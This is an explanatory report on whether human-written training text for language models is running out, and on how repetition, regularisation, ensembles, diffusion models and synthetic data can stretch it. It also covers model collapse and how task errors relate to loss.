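Developers turn a crawl into clean text by stripping out menus, advertisements and page code, discarding spam and gibberish, and removing duplicates, since the same news story or software licence may appear on thousands of sites. Many then score the remaining pages for quality and drop the worst. Researchers have no standard measure of quality, so Villalobos and his co-authors use a working definition, under which one data set is better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better.

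How much web text survives filtering depends on how strict the filters are. Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb, a 5-trillion-token dataset, from Common Crawl. Their filters, not counting the removal of duplicates, took out about 30% of the text, and models trained on the result did better than models trained on hand-picked collections. Marion and colleagues filtered much more strictly. They started with a crawl that ordinary filters had already cut to 20% of its original size, and ranked the remaining text by how well a language model could predict it. They got the best results after dropping half of that text too, leaving 10% of the original crawl. Adding the rejected text back seemed no better than repeating the 10% they had kept.

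FineWeb, a widely used open collection, has over 15 trillion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated English text from Common Crawl, according to *ExPe* (2025). About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. If those pages are average in length, they hold almost 60 trillion tokens, so about a quarter of the English text remained after cleaning and deduplication.

By the 10% to 40% rule, all of Common Crawl contains between 13 and 52 trillion tokens of clean text. The largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025 are already about that size. The figure of 300 trillion is based on the assumptions that developers can also collect the rest of Google's index, which is about four times the size of Common Crawl, and that they train on the collected text more than once.

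The shortage is worse in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national data sets for AI. If that share applied to tokens, the indexed web would hold under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering.

Filters increasingly have to handle text that language models wrote. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is between a tenth and a quarter of what all internet users were uploading, but it is not the machine-written share of the web, because much of this output never reaches a public page. Villalobos and his co-authors left machine-written text out of their model of what people upload, but no one can tell who wrote the pages in Google's index by counting them.

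Website owners can also ask crawlers to keep out, or put their text behind a login or a paywall. The estimate covers pages in Google's index whether or not developers may train on them, so it is too high if publishers admit search engines but refuse AI companies. In January 2026, *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* ("With nothing more to learn, will AI stop needing humans?"), an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, described much of the remaining good text as restricted by copyright or very expensive. It cited lawsuits by the New York Times and various authors against OpenAI and others, but gave no figure for how much text developers have lost to these restrictions.

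### When developers would use it up

To forecast when the text will run out, Villalobos and his co-authors compared the stock with the growth of training sets. Between 2010 and 2024, the data sets for large language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and by 2024 the largest had around 10 trillion tokens. The team combined a projection that continues this trend with one that starts from a forecast of compute and assumes the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations, so if N is D/20, then D = √(20C/6). The combined projection reaches the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. At that point, a model would train on roughly 400 trillion tokens with 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

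The date depends on how much developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule of thumb recommends. They often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the text runs out in 2027. At a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about ten times the recommended ratio.

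This forecast replaced one from 2022, in which the group wrongly predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. The group had put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of good text came from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. But Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could be better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The web had hardly grown; the estimate rose because researchers changed their views on which text was good enough and how often a model could use it, and those views could change again.

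Epoch AI lists the sizes of training sets up to August 2025. These are some of the largest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training set, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
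| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |

The largest set grew from 15 to 36 trillion tokens in the year to April 2025, a factor of 2.4, which matches the earlier trend. But Kimi K2 used hardly more text than Llama 3 had 15 months earlier. Some smaller projects use less still. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and about 6 trillion for Olmo 3. None of these totals shows how much of the text was human-written or how much was repeated. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the effective stock. That figure deserves little weight, because Epoch AI gives no basis for it and lists only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day.

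A training set of 300 trillion tokens would be 8.3 times the size of Qwen3's 36 trillion. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, they would reach that size in late 2027. Epoch AI has also published two faster growth rates, 2.7 and 3.7 times a year, which would move the date to mid-2027 and the end of 2026, respectively. All three dates fall within the original interval.

Outsiders can no longer check this well, because some developers have stopped disclosing the size of their training sets. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), no size was given for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B. On the old trend, the largest training set would have reached about 130 trillion tokens by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for compute and chips but none for training text.

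Epoch AI returned to the question in *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI expects the leading models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025. Under the rule of thumb, text has to grow as the square root of compute, or about 32 times. Growing Qwen3's training set by that much would take over 1,100 trillion tokens, which is above the top of the interval for the stock. Epoch AI therefore accepts that human-written text might run out by 2030, but argues that data in general will not, because developers can turn to images, video and machine-written text.

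### What the stock leaves out

Private writing is the largest omission. Villalobos and his co-authors estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. The messaging figure is probably too low, because the team converts an average of 5.66 words per message to 4.5 tokens, while its own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. Private text and a generous count of the indexed web would together bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The team doubts that developers will get much of the private text, because using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, rival companies hold the text, and much of it is probably low quality.

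The count also misses printed books that aren't on the open web. A hundred million books of 100,000 words each would come to 12.5 trillion tokens, less than Llama 3's training set. Books might considerably improve the quality of a training set but cannot make it much larger.

Video looks more plentiful. People upload about a trillion seconds of it to YouTube each year. If every second contained rapid speech, ten years of uploads would yield about 33 trillion tokens of transcript, roughly as many as Qwen3 was trained on. The pictures add more, but how much depends on what a model can learn about language from them. Villalobos and his co-authors assume that an image or a second of video is worth 30 tokens of text, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. In a separate analysis of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that developers could use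 between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by then, including images, video and audio. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how useful the other media are.

### What more text would buy

The data term in the Chinchilla formula, 410.7/D^0.28, shows how much these quantities matter:

| Training text | Tokens | Data term, nats | Reduction from 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training set | 15 trillion | 0.084 | – |
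| Qwen3's training set | 36 trillion | 0.066 | 1.3 times |
| Effective stock of public text | 300 trillion | 0.036 | 2.3 times |
| Raw text with private writing added | 3 quadrillion | 0.019 | 4.4 times |
| Epoch AI's highest figure for all media | 20 quadrillion | 0.011 | 7.5 times |
| A thousandfold reduction | 8 × 10^23 | 0.00008 | 1,000 times |

The entire effective stock of text is 20 times the size of Llama 3's training set, but training on all of it would cut the data term by a factor of only 2.3. A thousandfold cut would take 1000^(1/0.28), or about 10^10.7, times as much text as Llama 3's training set, which is about 250 million times the text on the whole web.

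Paying people to write more text would not help much. Villalobos and his co-authors calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If all of those words were as good as the existing stock, adding them would lower the data term by about 7%.

These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, which came from models trained on at most 500 billion tokens. With the corrected data exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.37, the data term falls faster as text is added. Twenty times the text cuts it threefold, and a thousandfold cut takes about 10^8 times the text, which is still hundreds of thousands of times the size of the whole web.

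A developer who has run out of text can still enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model can improve it as much as about 100 times more compute would with unlimited text. After that the gains level off. At a compute exponent of about 1/6, 100 times more compute roughly halves the reducible loss.

So collecting more human text cannot cut the reducible loss a thousandfold, even if the stock is a hundred times larger than estimated. The argument does not apply directly to error rates, which can fall faster than the loss, as they did between Gopher and Chinchilla. It also does not cover possible gains from text that people did not write, or from better training methods applied to the same text.

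### The "peak data" debate

Ilya Sutskever argues that pre-training is reaching its limits partly because text is running short. 아시아경제 reported that he told an audience developers had nearly exhausted the internet and would struggle to reach the next level of intelligence by scaling up alone. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University told the newspaper that large models had already been trained on most of the public web, and that gains from further text shrink rapidly because much of it is duplicated or reworked.

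Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, went further in a livestream covered in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, saying that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the estimates, since Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal only 7% of the raw indexed web. It may be nearly true of the clean part of Common Crawl.

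Agreement on this view looks broader than it is because sources repeat the same estimate. A Data Stewards commentary on the *AI Index Report 2026* highlights the report's passage on peak data, which includes projections that text will run out between 2026 and 2032. That interval comes from Villalobos and his co-authors, so it is not separate evidence. They themselves think developers will probably get around the shortage through machine-written text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning.

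People at the laboratories have mostly accepted that human text is limited but denied that this will stop them. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data, meaning text written by models (Fortune, 2024). He argued that the quality of text matters more than its origin, since people also write poor text, but he had reservations about relying too heavily on synthetic data. By February 2026 the "data wall" was a standard opening topic for a lecture. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a talk at Berkeley by a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, started there and moved on to "model-amplified data" and a future in which developers design what a model reads instead of collecting it.

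*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, November 2026) relays a long-running Stanford study's finding that scaling is hitting limits, but a shortage of text is not the only possible cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown in pre-training to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. A researcher at Epoch AI told the publication that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. If this explanation is right, pre-training has paused and can resume.

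Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) falls between the two camps. It argues that scarce text is already somewhat reducing the gains from pre-training, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text. The overall pace kept up because developers had new methods, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The essay doesn't measure either effect.

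Forethought also separates the quantity of data from its quality and coverage. Filtering can raise a training set's average quality only to the level of the best human writing in it. To go further, developers have to create better examples themselves. Gaps in coverage can persist in a training set of any size. The web has a vast amount of finished code, for example, but little that shows how a good researcher chooses experiments, and another hundred trillion tokens of ordinary web pages would add few examples of that.

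## The view that existing text can be made to go further

Some researchers accept that clean text is limited and ask how much more a model could learn from existing text. A developer can train on it many times, change the training method so that repetition does less harm, or have a model write new text based on the old. Researchers usually report the gain as a multiplier on the data. If a new method needs 200 million tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary method reaches with a billion, its multiplier is five.

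### Why repeated text teaches less

When a model first trains on a sentence, its wrong guesses mostly come from gaps in what it has learned about language and the world, so correcting them also helps it predict other text. By the tenth pass, it has partly memorised the sentence and already gives the right words a high probability. The corrections are then small, and much of what is left to learn is specific to that sentence. For example, if a page says that a meeting has moved to room 212, memorising the number lowers the loss on that page but does not help the model predict other pages.

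Memorising can also make a model worse. A model that has memorised what follows a familiar phrase gives very low probabilities to other continuations, so its loss is high when one of them appears in new text. Larger models are more prone to this overfitting because they have more parameters in which to store details.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which one part of each sequence carries a general pattern and another part is specific to that sequence. It proves that when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, ordinary training can produce a model that minimises the training loss by relying almost entirely on the specific part. The model then does well on the text it has seen without learning the general pattern.

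### How many passes are worth making

The standard measurements of training on repeated text come from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text, with some runs making as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In one set of experiments, they kept compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

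They then adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an effective number of tokens, D′:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant 15 comes from fitting the formula to their runs. It means that each repeated pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, which gives these values:

| Passes | Value of the last pass, compared with new text | Value of all passes, in multiples of the text |
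|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 85% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 57% | 7.8 |
| 16 | 38% | 10.5 |
| 60 | 2% | 15.7 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16 |

Training on the same text four times is therefore nearly as good as having four times as much text, and no number of passes is better than having 16 times as much. The table shows why Villalobos and colleagues capped their multiplier at five.

The formula cannot represent overfitting, because an extra pass never raises the loss it predicts. In practice, the loss of some models, including ones that made 44 passes, rose partway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, could prevent this. They did not test that idea, and later researchers took it up.

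Their results also show that, with 100 million distinct tokens, the lowest loss came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the single-pass optimum. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half. After filtering, one public web collection has roughly 100 million tokens in Basque or Punjabi, so this is already a realistic limit for some languages.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

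In September 2025, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University studied how best to train a language model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute (*Pre-training under infinite compute*). They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard method, making more passes over the text and using bigger models, but this soon stopped working. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

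Their first change was to the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder to store a detail that appears once. Developers usually set the weight decay to 0.1. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each model size, bigger models did better again, and the loss followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

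L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 nats of its limit of 3.43, so a bigger model of the same kind would gain almost nothing more from these 200 million tokens.

To get below that limit, the group trained an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same text, each with a different random start and order of documents, and averaged their scores for the next token. As models were added, the ensemble's loss approached a limit of its own, and the remaining gap shrank roughly as one over the number of models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the limit for a single model of any size. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this kind of gain with a theory that when several features of the text would each help with a prediction, one training run tends to learn only one of them, and separate runs learn different ones.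 Averaging also makes some overfitting useful, as ensembles did best when each model made more passes over the text, with less weight decay, than would be best for a single model.

The estimated limit for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17. The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach it, but that figure is an extrapolation because nobody can train such an ensemble. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match it.

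An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. The group largely avoided this extra compute by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger system. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble had 3.32, and the new model had 3.36. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its improvement over the best single model.

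The largest data saving the paper reports, 17.5-fold, is in mathematics. The group took Llama 3.2, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

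That comparison favours the ensemble. The run on 73 billion tokens used another team's original settings, whereas Kim and colleagues had tuned their own. On the smaller collection, repeated passes and a change in the number of examples processed before each update raised the score from 30.6% to 35.8% before any ensembling, and similar tuning might have helped the larger run. Kim and colleagues moved this result from the abstract to an appendix in the conference version of the paper. The error rates also help to interpret the data multiplier. The model got 76% of answers wrong before the extra training and the ensemble got 59% wrong, so errors fell by about a fifth.

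### The distance to frontier scale

The main Stanford experiments used 200 million tokens, and Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, 180,000 times as many. The group repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still 22,500 times fewer than Qwen3's, and the multiplier stayed above five. The group then fitted a scaling law to each method. The exponents for text were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the estimated loss floors were between 1.89 and 1.96.

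Kim and colleagues' methods improved the coefficient in the scaling law and left the exponent almost unchanged, as Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis would predict. If two methods share an exponent and a floor, using the better one is equivalent to multiplying the data by the same factor at every scale. Kim and colleagues therefore expect the gain to persist with far more text, though they call the fits noisy. For the same reason, the gain would never grow. With exponents this small, a data multiplier of 5.17 cuts the reducible loss by about a third, and a thousandfold cut would take at least 10^12.5 times as much text, which is more than the Chinchilla formula requires.

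The method also uses a great deal of compute. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would be used to train a 10-million-parameter model in a single pass. The ensemble had five models, each 140 times larger than that and trained for about 16 passes, so it took roughly 11,000 times the compute. Applying the same recipe to Qwen3's training set would take about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, about 80 times the compute of the training run that Villalobos and colleagues expect will exhaust the public text. Text could therefore run out long before developers have enough compute to use it this thoroughly.

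Researchers have since looked for ways to use the compute more efficiently. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that with an earlier recipe for repeated text, loss on a 100-million-token dataset fell to 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP and then rose as compute increased. The recipe had kept weight decay fixed while the model and the number of passes grew. Baron and colleagues fitted rules for raising weight decay with both. Better settings alone only delayed the rise in loss, but with ensembles added, their loss was 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20.

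By their rule of thumb, a second ensemble member becomes a better use of compute than a bigger model or more passes once the budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is again the number of distinct tokens. For a billion tokens the threshold is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a small fraction of the compute used to train Chinchilla. For 36 trillion tokens it is about 8 × 10^29, thousands of times more than the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs have passed. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens and may not hold for much larger datasets. If it does, ensembles will be practical for small languages and specialist subjects well before they are for the web as a whole.

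In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for an ensemble by saving many versions of a model during a single training run. Every two passes through the data, they raised the learning rate, which moves the parameters away from their current values, then lowered it again and saved the result. Each new version also learned from the previous one's predicted probabilities. On 100 million tokens, this method took 56 passes in total to match an ordinary eight-model ensemble that took 256. Continuing from 256 to 960 passes lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987.

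Their multiplier is 12.9, but they measured it against a baseline from a public competition, so it isn't comparable with the Stanford figure of 5.17. By the same measure, the ordinary ensemble already had a multiplier of about 10. The new method therefore improved on that by a factor of about 1.3.

There is less evidence from larger training sets. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a design that runs text through some of the same layers more than once, which lets a model do more computation without more parameters. The paper reports that a model of this design with 700 million parameters needed 233 billion tokens to match the loss of a standard design after 400 billion. That is a multiplier of 1.7, in an experiment with about a ninetieth as much text as Qwen3 was trained on.

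### Diffusion models and masked text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns by predicting hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The training procedure hides a different random share of the tokens each time it uses a passage, so a second pass over the same passage requires different predictions.

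In 2025, several teams found that diffusion language models gained more from repetition than autoregressive ones did. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that, with 100 million distinct tokens, loss fell by 67% for diffusion models and by 48% for autoregressive models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at a larger scale, with 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code and a training budget equivalent to about 1.5 trillion tokens. It also reports that a billion-parameter diffusion model trained on only a billion tokens of text, repeated many times, scored over 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

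Researchers disagree about what causes this advantage. Ni and colleagues attribute it partly to the freedom to predict tokens in any order, and report that adding random noise to autoregressive models helped but did not close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that autoregressive models can match diffusion models with suitable regularisation.

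Xu and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of model the same weight decay. These are their losses for models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual value, 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much higher, tuned for the autoregressive model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model was clearly better with the usual weight decay, but the difference nearly disappeared with strong weight decay. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the last row does not show that the autoregressive model was better. The smaller difference does suggest that earlier comparisons mostly measured how badly the autoregressive models overfit.

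Hiding tokens still helped a little when Xu and colleagues kept the autoregressive design and the strong weight decay. They also trained the model to predict the next token from passages with some tokens hidden at random, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it requires processing every passage twice.

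### Text written by models

Synthetic data can be as simple as an existing page in different words. A developer gives a model a web page, asks for the same content in the style of an encyclopedia article, and trains a new model on both versions. Because the wording differs, memorising one version doesn't help the new model much with the other.

In practice, training extracts only part of the information in a text, and rewording a fact may make it easier for a model to learn. A model's rewriting of its own training text cannot contain more information about the world than the original did. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that transforming a data set cannot increase the information in it. But the theorem doesn't limit how much of that information a model learns.

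Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured the gain from rewriting under the same limit of 200 million real tokens. They tuned the number of passes and the weight decay for every method, and tested each model on ordinary web text. With 32 rewrites of each document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. Further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much.

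Each of the 164,000 documents was rewritten 32 times, and the rewrites averaged 708 tokens, for a total of about 3.7 billion tokens. They had the same effect as 96 million more tokens of real text, so one new human-written token was worth nearly 40 synthetic ones. Without a comparison of this kind, readers can infer little about how much a model learned from a report that it trained on trillions of synthetic tokens.

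Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64. Another method raised it to 1.80 by splitting each document at intervals and inserting reasoning at each break to explain how the next part followed from what came before. With these longer documents, models could train for about five times as many steps before they overfitted.

The main weakness of the experiment is that an outside model, Llama 3.1, did the rewriting. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models on around 15 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge that was never in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give some evidence against it. When they made the student model five times larger, and so closer in ability to the rewriter, the gain grew. If the student had simply been copying a more knowledgeable model, the gain should have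 shrunk. The test doesn't show what would happen at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to do the rewriting.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a test without that weakness. Its method learns how documents in the training set relate to one another and uses this to write new ones. One set of models had 10 billion distinct tokens of real text and trained on 200 billion tokens in total, while another had 50 billion and trained on a trillion. In both cases, models trained with synthetic documents did better than models that used the same compute to repeat the real text 20 times. These tests used at least 50 times as much real text as the Stanford ones, so they are better evidence that the approach works with large training sets.

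Problems with checked answers are a different kind of synthetic data. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a mathematical problem, run a program to find the correct ones, and train only on those. The program adds information the model lacked about which attempts were right, so the data processing inequality sets no limit here. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the same idea. These methods can produce almost unlimited practice in mathematics and programming, but no program can check most of what people write about history, law or other people.

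### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described how this happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, and called it model collapse. The models lose rare cases first.

Suppose that one document in a collection of a million mentions an obscure fact, and that a model learns every frequency in the collection perfectly. The developer has this model write a million new documents and trains the next model on those alone. On average one of them will mention the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case, neither the next model nor any of its successors can learn the fact. If the fact survives, the risk is similar in the next generation. The chance that it has vanished is 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

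A fact that appears in a thousand of the million documents is much safer, since its frequency typically changes by only about 3% in each generation. The text therefore loses rare material and becomes steadily more uniform. Real models can lose rare cases faster, because developers often set them to favour likely words when generating text. Losing rare cases matters for removing the last errors, since a model that is already right about common things makes many of its remaining mistakes on rare ones.

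The obscure fact is lost only if the human text is thrown away. If every generation trains on the original million documents as well as the new ones, the fact always appears in the training text at least once. The 2025 Stanford experiments support this. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it write text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new model did not collapse, and it did better than the best single model they had trained at that size and about as well as the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

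Filtering synthetic text can remove garbled or false passages before the next model learns from them, but it cannot restore a fact that no synthetic document mentions. A filter that selects for typical writing could even discard more of the rare material. Keeping the human text is a more dependable protection, and developers already have archives of the web from before language models wrote much of it. Model collapse is therefore mainly a risk for developers who can no longer separate human text from machine text in what they collect, and it doesn't show that synthetic data is useless.

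### What the gains add up to

A generous estimate multiplies all the gains together. The cautious column below uses measured results where possible and omits the two smallest-scale or least-tested additions. The generous column uses the highest figures, including extrapolated limits.

| Source of the gain | Cautious | Generous | Distinct text in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | 5 | 16 | Up to 178 billion tokens |
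| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 | 5.17 | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Rewriting | 1.48 | 1.80 | 200 million |
| Predicting from masked text | – | 1.3 | 200 to 400 million |
| Looped design | – | 1.7 | 233 to 400 billion |
| Product | 28 | 330 | |

The combined gain is probably below the generous figure, because several of these methods address the same problem. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats strong regularisation, ensembles and an early stage of training on artificial data as competing ways to use spare compute when text runs out. Some combinations do work. In the 2026 Stanford experiments, rewriting lowered the estimated limit for ensembles by at least 0.12 nats, but training models on text from an earlier model of the same size did not lower it, apparently because that technique already works like a small ensemble.

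By the original Chinchilla formula, 28 times more useful data cuts the data term by a factor of 2.5, and 330 times more cuts it by a factor of 5. Developers could also collect more text. The public web holds roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct clean text, nearly seven times Llama 3's training set. Using all of it would raise the generous estimate from 330 to about 2,200 times more useful data, which would cut the data term by a factor of 8.6, or by a factor of 17 with the steeper exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues prefer.

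Under the original Chinchilla fit, where the exponent for text is 0.28, a thousandfold cut in errors needs 10^10.7 times as much data. Even the generous total of 2,200 times as much useful data is too small by a factor of more than 20 million. Under the corrected fit, where the exponent is 0.37, it is too small by a factor of nearly 60,000. The exponent would have to be about 0.9 for that total to be enough.

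## The view that task errors fall faster than loss

Even on generous assumptions, developers cannot extract enough from existing text to cut the reducible loss a thousandfold. Some researchers think this matters less than it seems, because people care whether an answer is right or a program works, and a model can get much better at that while its loss falls only slightly. Developers can also train a model directly to get tasks right, which does not require more human-written text.

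### How a small fall in loss can correct many answers

The loss is an average over every token, and few tokens decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 49% and the wrong answer 51%. If it always picks the likelier answer, raising the right answer's probability to 51% takes it from always wrong to always right, but lowers the loss on that token by only 0.04 nats. Averaged over a page of 1,000 tokens, the loss falls by 0.00004 nats per token.

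Long answers also magnify small gains. Suppose a solution to a maths problem takes 200 tokens and one wrong token spoils it. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time gets 13% of its solutions right. At 99.9%, it gets 82% right, although the loss on those tokens has fallen by less than 0.01 nats. A test that counts only fully correct solutions shows a sudden jump, even if the model improved steadily.

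However, the jump comes in the middle of the range. Raising per-token accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts failed solutions from 18% to 2%, about the same factor as the tenfold cut in token errors. Once failures are rare, reducing them another tenfold requires reducing token errors another tenfold.

Chinchilla made nearly a fifth fewer errors than Gopher on MMLU with a total loss only 3% lower, but its reducible loss was also nearly a fifth lower, at 0.25 against 0.30. This is only one pair of models on one exam, but if errors generally fell in proportion to reducible loss, a thousandfold cut in errors would be as hard as a thousandfold cut in reducible loss.

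### Predicting errors from loss and compute

In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues fitted a formula that links the loss, L, to a model's average error rate on a set of tasks:

error rate = a − b·e^(−cL)

The constants a, b and c are positive and depend on the tasks and the training text. At a very high loss, the error rate is close to a, which is roughly what guessing would give. As the loss falls, each equal drop removes more errors than the one before. But the loss can't go below the irreducible loss, so the formula implies a minimum error rate. Close to that limit, the error rate above the minimum shrinks only in proportion to the reducible loss. The formula is useful for comparing training runs that still make many mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect a thousand times fewer errors.

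A relation between loss and task errors also holds only for one kind of training text, so a developer who changes the data has to fit it again. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, provided they trained on the same data. Better-chosen text might therefore bring fewer errors at the same loss. Individual tasks are less predictable than averages. Lourie and others found in earlier work that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. On some tasks, models stay at zero and then improve abruptly, and on a few they get worse as they grow.

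Accuracy is hard to forecast from models that all score zero, because their scores show no trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a Stanford team (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by making the test easier in small steps. They used Delphi, a public family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without help, models below 10^22 FLOP got almost nothing right. When given half the words of a worked solution, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The team fitted accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast scores on the original test.

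Their best version, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token, used only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. It predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. That model's actual accuracy was 25.9%, and an ordinary fit to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

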